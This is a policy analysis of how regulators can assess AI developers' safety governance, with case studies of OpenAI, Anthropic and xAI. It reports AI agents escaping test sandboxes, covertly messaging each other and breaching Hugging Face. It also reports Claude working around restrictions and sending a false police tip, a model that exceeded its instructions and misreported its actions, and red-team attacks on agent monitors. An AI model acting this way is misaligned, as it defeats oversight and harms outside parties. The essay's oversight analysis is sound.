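A developer's published framework is the obvious place to look for missing controls. Earlier versions show when the company changed a threshold, and officials can check whether a release followed soon afterwards. The framework is weaker evidence of whether staff obeyed it, and they may be working from another document. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may have an innocent reason for having two documents, such as reluctance to make every internal ambition legally enforceable,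 but officials still need to know which one the safety team uses to make decisions.

Risk reports, in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable, contain more evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviews a 186-page example and finds alarming details that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose. He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for such reports that an unwilling developer couldn't game.

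Even a willing developer may not support its conclusions well. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR added that the report depended substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, so an ordinary reader couldn't test much of the argument.

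Scorecards are meant to compare developers using public material. The historical baseline is from 2025, when Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored sixteen companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, starting in 2023. The researchers broke the commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief could run. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.

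Later grades were no better. Outside experts graded the developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, and the best mark was a C+. An authority can use scores like these to choose where to look first, but the scores reward disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. OpenAI scored high in 2025, yet its models broke out of a test environment the following summer.

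### Incident reports and the temptation to hide

Incident reports are the best routine evidence of whether a company finds and corrects its faults, particularly when officials read several together. One escape from a test environment may be bad luck, but a second escape through the same vulnerability six months later shows that the company had not fixed it.

The developer decides what it has noticed and how to classify it, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident gives it wide discretion. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside an evaluation and only if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's servers during a test without injuring anyone may fall outside both provisions. Newsom's order asked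 experts to consider adding incidents like the Hugging Face breach, with recommendations due by 16 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). There is no federal reporting duty, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

A developer that reports ten incidents may have better monitoring than one that reports none. An authority that ranks developers only by their incident totals could therefore target the one that looked hardest for problems.

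Penalties for reported incidents give companies a reason to hide them. Suppose officials discover one in ten hidden incidents and fine the company $1 million for each one they find. The expected fine for hiding an incident is then $100,000. If an honest report would cost more than that in penalties, legal fees and lost customers, a company that cares only about money will keep quiet. It may also stop looking for incidents so that it has none to report. An authority can respond by raising the fine for concealment, increasing the chance of discovery, or reducing what an honest report costs the company.

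Aviation has long made honesty less risky with a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people who report problems. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of unsafe events from pilots and other aviation workers, removing their names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate acts, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't use it.

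A version for AI developers could waive the fine for an incident that the company reports promptly and then fixes, while keeping heavy penalties for concealment. It would have to be narrower than the pilots' scheme, because a pilot who reports a mistake doesn't usually profit from the flight, but a developer might treat a guaranteed waiver as permission to run risky tests. Repeated incidents with the same cause should therefore lose the protection. The waiver also can't stop officials from acting on a danger that the report reveals, so no safe harbour can fully protect honest companies, and an override may hurt them more than a fine.

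California considered a much broader protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version of the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified. That would have rewarded a company for passing an inspection, even if it disclosed nothing afterwards. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

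### What whistleblowers can add

Employees can tell an authority what the company's documents leave out, such as whether managers skipped a test, whether the summary given to the committee omitted the worst results, and what happened to the last person who tried to stop a release.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer outside the safety team who notices strange network traffic may not qualify for these protections, though California's general labour law covers staff who report lawbreaking. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act, so employees in New York must rely on the state's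 general law. AB 1405 extends protection to people who work for registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Whistleblowers are often people who lost an internal argument, so it can be hard to tell whether their complaints reveal a structural failure or a policy disagreement. The newsletter AI Central reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that both were gambling with lives. That may be right, but it is a judgment about risk and could be true even if both companies had excellent controls. A complaint that the head of product changed a threshold after seeing the test results would help an investigator more, because someone can check it against dated files. Officials should ask a whistleblower for dates, documents and the names of others who were present. They should also protect the source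 when they follow these up, because in a small safety team the wording of a question may be enough to identify who talked.

### Audits, and who pays for them

An independent auditor can check a company's account of its controls against its records. The California laws are meant to keep auditors independent. SB 813 lets a designated auditor accept a normal market fee, but no payment that depends on the result. Mondaq reports that under AB 1405, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the company in the previous twelve months. They must also keep their records for at least ten years.

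None of this requires a developer to undergo an audit, and SB 813 expressly rules out making one a condition of developing or operating a model in California. The chance to cite an audit in court gives companies some reason to commission one, but a company that worries about the result can decline. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company, so an authority may still have to ask for a copy. The company also decides whether to hire the same auditor next year, which puts pressure on the auditor to please it even if contingent fees are banned.

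Audits can also be too narrow in scope. A California "covered" audit concerns the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, which may not include those that isolate a test environment. AI Central objects that the remedies companies proposed after the Hugging Face breach, including audits and embedded evaluators, ignored the engineering decisions that had allowed it. That objection applies to audits that only review paperwork, but an auditor could examine the test environment if the audit's scope included it. The newsletter also argues that large developers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, which is a good reason to limit audits to the most capable models.

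Short technical exercises already do this for one kind of control. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic in March, and another did it at OpenAI in October with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. An authority learns more from such a result than from a certificate that a monitoring system exists, and it can later check whether the company fixed the vulnerabilities.

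### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can stay long enough to see how a company behaves between inspections. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the business they assess.

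OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research, for example, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because an authority would at least know where to send a subpoena.

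METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest inside account of a developer so far. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began before Anthropic's embedded programme and was separate from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

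METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that scores on this index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

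Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason not to give staff surveys much weight in a risk report.

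METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

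The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because it suggested the figure was comfortably below 2 when the company itself saw a close call. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

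Because the two versions differ, an authority has reason to ask whether Anthropic followed its control. The directors had what they needed to apply the threshold if they read the private version, but not if they read only the public sentence. METR's published findings don't show which they read, because METR was studying the speed of research, not the board.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important gaps, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted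 that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That is a good reason to keep the evidence off the internet, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality. The regulator would need good security, because everyone who receives the evidence becomes another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

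METR's independence has limits too. It runs on donations, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, but it can't evaluate the company again without permission. An authority could reduce that dependence by giving evaluators a legal right of access and requiring them to send the authority an unredacted report.

### Models that never leave the building

The acceleration METR measured came largely from models the public couldn't use. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. This is *internal deployment*, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

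A developer's internal models can be more dangerous than its public ones. Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and giving models permission to change code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers don't have access to these models, so a regulator misses most of the warnings it would get about a released product.

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the law. First, it is unclear which internal systems the law covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address internal use explicitly, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The European Union's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, unless they serve only scientific research. Second, staff can modify an internal model every day, while the state receives a summary each quarter. Third, officials see what the company chooses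 to summarise. Under both state laws, they receive confidential accounts of the risks without the underlying test data, and no independent party has to verify those accounts.

Officials can't ask useful questions about a model until they know it exists. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safeguards, before they start using a powerful model internally, and share the critical information with government agencies. A simpler first step would be a confidential register of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would record when employees first used each model, what the model had permission to do, and who approved that use and when. Officials could then see, for example, if a model was approved three weeks after employees started using it.

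### Documents the company has to produce

An authority with legal powers can demand information that is only indirectly available from the other sources. American attorneys general can issue subpoenas, the FTC can compel documents and testimony, and Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the European Commission request information and evaluate a model.

The most useful demands are specific. To learn whether the safety team can block a release or training run, officials can ask for every objection it raised to one in the past two years and what happened next. They can compare a test's full results with the summary the committee received. Dated drafts of a threshold will show whether managers changed it before or after they saw the score, and a list of known faults, with the date engineers closed each one, will show whether repairs happen. If the same fault reopened under three different managers,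 dismissing the current manager is unlikely to help.

Board minutes are especially important to check because a gap in them can be evidence, as it was in the Blue Bell case. But minutes are short, and a well-advised company writes them with a future lawsuit in mind. It may also route sensitive discussions through its lawyers to make them confidential, or give investigators more files than they can review. Interviewing the people who wrote the original documents helps with all of these problems.

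Heavy use of subpoenas, like fines for reported incidents, can discourage candor. If every frank email becomes an exhibit, engineers will stop writing them, and the safety team will lose a record it needs as much as the regulator does. An authority should therefore keep its demands narrow and treat a written internal objection as a sign that at least one control was working. Before it requests any evidence, it should also order the company to preserve its records, because many companies delete chat messages automatically after a few weeks, and a test log that nobody saved can't be subpoenaed later.

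## Judging recent cases

Public evidence about the developers' recent troubles is less complete than what a subpoena would produce, but it is enough to try the five questions on real decisions. The possible verdicts are a structural failure in one company, an industry-wide failure, a policy disagreement, or not enough evidence. Some episodes need more than one verdict.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

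On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Within five days the board agreed to take him back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, resigned. The following week, *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) concluded that society could not rely on AI companies to regulate themselves, because commercial pressure was too strong.

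They assumed that the directors had acted out of caution about AI, which was a guess at the time. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. But two months later, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

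The board's motive matters less than its failure to enforce its decision. It used its power to dismiss the chief executive, and the employees and an investor reversed the dismissal within a week. A board that can't enforce a dismissal over candour probably can't enforce one over a dangerous model. This is a structural failure in one company, because the people who ran the control could not stop the business. Some doubt remains because the directors explained themselves so badly, and they might have kept enough of the staff if they had made a clear public case.

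New directors don't remove this weakness, since employees can still threaten to leave and rivals can still hire them. The narrower power to request a model's delay has worked better. Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no pushback, as Not For Private Gain report. Requests for more data had delayed other models. Lostri and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks too sweeping. However, delaying one model threatens the staff far less than losing the chief executive did, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why the committee asked for those delays.

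### Promises that depend on rivals

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally if it could not make a model safe in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Time reported that under the new policy, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

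Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework*, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

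These conditions are stricter than the one-line versions in circulation, and they stop OpenAI from adopting weaker safeguards than the least careful company, but they still let that company set the standard. If its safeguards blocked 60 of every 100 dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99 to blocking 61 and still be more protective. The only remaining check would be the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI would make about itself. That judgment is easy to make once a similar model is on sale, because each further release adds only a little to the existing danger.

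Both texts suggest an industry-wide failure, because in both the developer's caution depends on what its competitors do. But blaming competitors is also convenient for a developer. Anthropic's account is somewhat more credible because it separates the measures the company will take alone, such as embedded evaluators, from those it wants everyone to adopt together. Someone who thinks Anthropic should have kept its promise regardless of what others did disagrees with the company about policy, and may well have a good case.

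The five questions work poorly when a company has withdrawn a promise. Staff can't break a rule that the company has repealed, so the next release will look compliant. An investigator would want to know whether Anthropic's leaders expected a particular model to fail the old rule when they changed it, as the head of product presumably did at the invented Larkfield. The investigator could learn this from dated drafts and board papers, but not from the public announcement.

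### Who can say no under OpenAI's framework

A different problem is how much of the rest of the *Preparedness Framework* is binding. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found requests for safety measures but no demands. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group that assesses dangerous models. He can reject its advice or decide without it, and the framework says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse his decision "where necessary".

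Some of this criticism is weak. Coggins and colleagues treat the framework as just a PDF file, but by that reasoning no company policy could require anything. They also object that it prioritizes only three of 24 categories of AI risk, but a document about mass casualties can reasonably leave discrimination or misinformation to other rules. Their point that Altman co-led the board's safety committee was out of date, since he had left it in September 2024. The finding about the advisory group still holds. The experts can only advise, so any force the framework has must come from the chief executive or the board.

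*Not For Private Gain* points out that the framework doesn't mention the safety committee's power to halt releases, because OpenAI has not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring.

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so it might have compelled OpenAI to keep the promises in its *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, however, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level and applies largely to models that OpenAI releases externally. If that reading is right, the state would find OpenAI's strictest promises the hardest to enforce.

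OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused its largest planned training run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August and designated its Astra model as Critical on 1 September, while the old framework was still in force.

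OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter network access and other safeguards for Astra. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether safeguards chosen for one model count as a standard. *Not For Private Gain* calls the safeguards improvised, which seems fair, although OpenAI slowed down while devising them. The advisers' weak position and the late rulebook are defects in OpenAI's own controls, and competition doesn't excuse either.

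### Grok's edited photographs

In late December 2025, users of X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and post the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, analysed a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

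X answered that it would treat people who prompted Grok for illegal material the same way as people who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and X announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. In early February Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make sexualised images of people who hadn't consented.

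Musk wants Grok to refuse less than other chatbots, and an official who dislikes its jokes or adult content has a policy disagreement with him. But no sensible company would choose to let its chatbot make sexualised pictures of children, or of women who never agreed to them. xAI's safeguard against these images was either missing or so weak that it failed on predictable requests. Reporters had shown in August 2025 that Grok's "spicy" video setting would undress celebrities, so xAI had months of warning.

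Competition is a poor explanation, because rivals also offered image editors that generally refused such requests, though users bypassed some of the refusals. The verdict is a structural failure in one company. The evidence is weakest on whether anyone inside the company could have stopped the feature. CNN reported, partly from anonymous sources, that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok's image tools and that three members of a small safety team had left in the preceding weeks. That fits the verdict, but an investigator would want to confirm the account with the three who left.

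### The tests that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI had several weeks of warning before the break-out that ended at Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's technical report, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI saw or did |
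|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed AI agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, neither of which the company allowed |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service; the security team opened an incident and closed a known hole |
| 7 July | The evaluations resumed |
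| 11–13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face peaked, and OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | An OpenAI alert went off; staff traced the attack to their own agents and disclosed it |

Hugging Face had by then detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, as KQED report.

OpenAI's account is fairly candid. Its systems for detecting signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning covered many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but nobody had switched them on for these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't understand what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI admits that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signs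 should have triggered a faster response.

Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It also asks whether the board's safety committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee would oversee the review after the attack, but no public document shows what the committee had heard before it.

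No outsider has publicly examined these governance questions. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved, but agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response, according to Mission Local. Their investigation covered 7 to 13 July according to Forlini, or 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Both periods begin after the warning in late May. California's emergency services office said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so the state received no mandatory report.

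State attorneys general may learn more. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) ordered the company to preserve material on any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. This order is well aimed, because a rejected recommendation from June would be better evidence of how OpenAI governs itself than the attack is. Alabama's attorney general has since opened an investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and so has California's.

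Even on OpenAI's account, there is a strong case that the failure was structural. OpenAI had a control but didn't apply it to a test in which models were supposed to practise hacking. Warnings reached only one team. After the crash, engineers repaired the service and reran the evaluations without understanding what had caused the crash. No single bad decision explains all this, and replacing one manager would not have fixed it. Delaware's judges are right that a bad outcome doesn't prove bad oversight, but OpenAI had warnings before this outcome.

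Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems. The failure is therefore common, but competition may not be the cause. Several companies may each have been careless about test environments, perhaps because they all underestimated how well their models could break out. An authority would need evidence that companies rushed tests or refused to spend money on precautions before it blamed competition.

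OpenAI's repair of the fault is easier to judge because something similar happened again. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network isolation and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

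Fifteen minutes is a great improvement on a week, but the response after that was less impressive. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is not public whether this alert counted as one of the most severe, but if it did, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That will help if the order was slow to take effect, but much less if staff were slow to decide to give it.

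### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders.

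The tip probably did little harm, because the police had marked it as spam. They were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

That suspension is a good sign because it covers far more than the test that went wrong. Anthropic's decision to publish the results is also a good sign, but the delay is a bad one. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations on 30 July, so it already knew that its tests could reach real organisations, yet the July tip did not become public until about September.

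Two months of silence could have different causes. If nobody monitored that type of test, Anthropic had much the same gap as OpenAI, and it was probably structural. If monitoring covered the test but missed one odd message among a great many, that looks more like a lapse. Or staff may have found the tip early and spent weeks deciding whom to tell, which would be a fault in how the company passes on bad news. The police complaint covers both detection and reporting, so it doesn't distinguish between these causes. The verdict isn't enough to identify the cause either, but knowing the date on which an employee first read the log would help a lot.

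### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent candidate for a control that worked. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, but the same persistence made it more likely to exceed its instructions.

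OpenAI evidently had a test for this behaviour, ran it, and gave up an October launch because of the result, without waiting for an accident or an official order. Kolter's testimony about earlier delays makes it easier to believe that safety objections influence the company's decisions.

The timing complicates this. OpenAI was under investigation in at least two states and had just halted its most advanced training after the escape on 20 September, so it may have held back a model that it would have released a year earlier. It may also have become stricter since the earlier GPT-6 Astra, or it may have tested the two models for different things. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found Astra, already on sale, more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

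Nobody outside the company knows who made the decision, either. If the safety team or the board's committee could have blocked the release against Altman's wishes, the controls can constrain him. If he agreed with them, the episode shows only that he was cautious in this case. So the controls probably worked, but the evidence doesn't show whether they would work against a determined chief executive. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and an authority could learn a good deal by asking how it did on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and whether anyone changed the pass mark in between.

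### What worried employees can prove

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop.

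OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Reports that "many" employees are worried don't give a number, and employees who talk to reporters aren't a random sample of a company. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, which is firmer evidence that the worry is widespread. But a widespread opinion among staff can still be wrong. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to restrain him, and a planned sale of their shares depended partly on the outcome.

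Even if all these employees are right about the danger, that doesn't mean their companies' controls have failed. They fear models that the companies have not released, and the controls are meant to hold back dangerous models. Employees who disagree about whether to stop training are disagreeing about policy.

The claim that models have been hard to contain is more useful because investigators could check it against incident logs. After the break-outs of summer 2026, a further series of escapes would be strong evidence that a company was not repairing its faults. Testimony can also show that the leaders knew about them. Neither company's board can now plausibly claim that nobody warned it, just as Boeing's directors could not after the first crash. An investigator would learn more from what the directors then asked, and whom they asked, than from the doubts themselves. On the evidence published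 so far, the Axios report doesn't support a finding of structural failure at either company.

### The cases against the five questions

The table leaves out the Axios report, which describes opinions about many decisions rather than a single one. "Unknown" means the question can't be answered from public evidence.

| Case | Is there a control for this risk? | Can its operators stop the business? | Was it used and followed? | Are faults found and corrected? | Would the defect survive a change of people or the reversal of one decision? | Verdict |
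|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Yes, the power to dismiss | No | Used, then undone within days | Partly; a committee can now halt releases | Probably | Structural failure |
| Anthropic's withdrawn promise, February 2026 | Weaker than before | Unknown | Unknown whether a model would have failed the old rule | Unknown | Yes, while competition lasts | Industry-wide failure, with a policy disagreement about stopping alone |
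| OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals | Yes, but out of date | Advisers can't; the board can | Arguable for Astra | A new version was in preparation in August | Yes | Industry-wide failure for the clause; structural defects in the rest |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Missing or very weak | Unknown | Unknown | Slowly, under outside pressure | Probably | Structural failure |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, but not switched on for these tests | Unclear at the time | No | Not before the attack; much faster since | Yes, until the repairs | Structural failure |
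| Anthropic's unintended actions, October 2026 | Unknown for these tests | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but late | Unknown | Not enough evidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Unknown until someone compares GPT-6.2 | No defect visible | Controls probably worked |

In four cases, it is unclear whether the people operating the control could stop the business. Companies publish thresholds and test results much more readily than they reveal who overruled whom, and the Altman affair was so informative only because the fight happened in public. Even there, the directors had every formal power they needed and still lost, so the test can't fully distinguish a weak control from a strong one used clumsily.

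OpenAI's record between July and November is hard to classify for a different reason. The company was changing while outsiders tried to judge it. It had a structural failure in July and held back a model in September, and both findings can be correct. An authority that wanted to act in December on the July failure would have to show that the defect still existed, which would require knowing who can now order a run to stop and how long they take to do it.

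## Deciding when the evidence is enough to act

An authority will rarely have complete proof that a developer's controls are broken, and waiting for it may mean waiting until an accident happens. It therefore has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. It can set automatic triggers, which are measurable conditions that oblige officials to act once a company meets them, or it can judge each case individually. Triggers are predictable and hard to avoid through lobbying, but they catch only problems that somebody thought to measure. Case-by-case judgement can take any evidence into account, but it also gives officials more room to justify delay.

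American bank supervisors have worked with both since the early 1990s.

### Closing a bank at 2%

During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent American lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, now section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. As a bank's capital shrinks, the regulator must take harsher steps. Except in the last row, the table uses the simplest of several capital measures, core capital as a share of assets.

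| Category | Capital | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must impose tougher steps, such as a forced sale of shares or new directors |
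| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The regulator has 90 days to close the bank or justify another course |

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) defines tangible equity as core capital plus certain preferred shares. A bank at the 2% line has $2 of its owners' money for every $100 of assets, so it would become insolvent if those assets lost more than 2% of their value. Congress set the line above zero so that regulators would step in while the bank could still repay most of what it owed.

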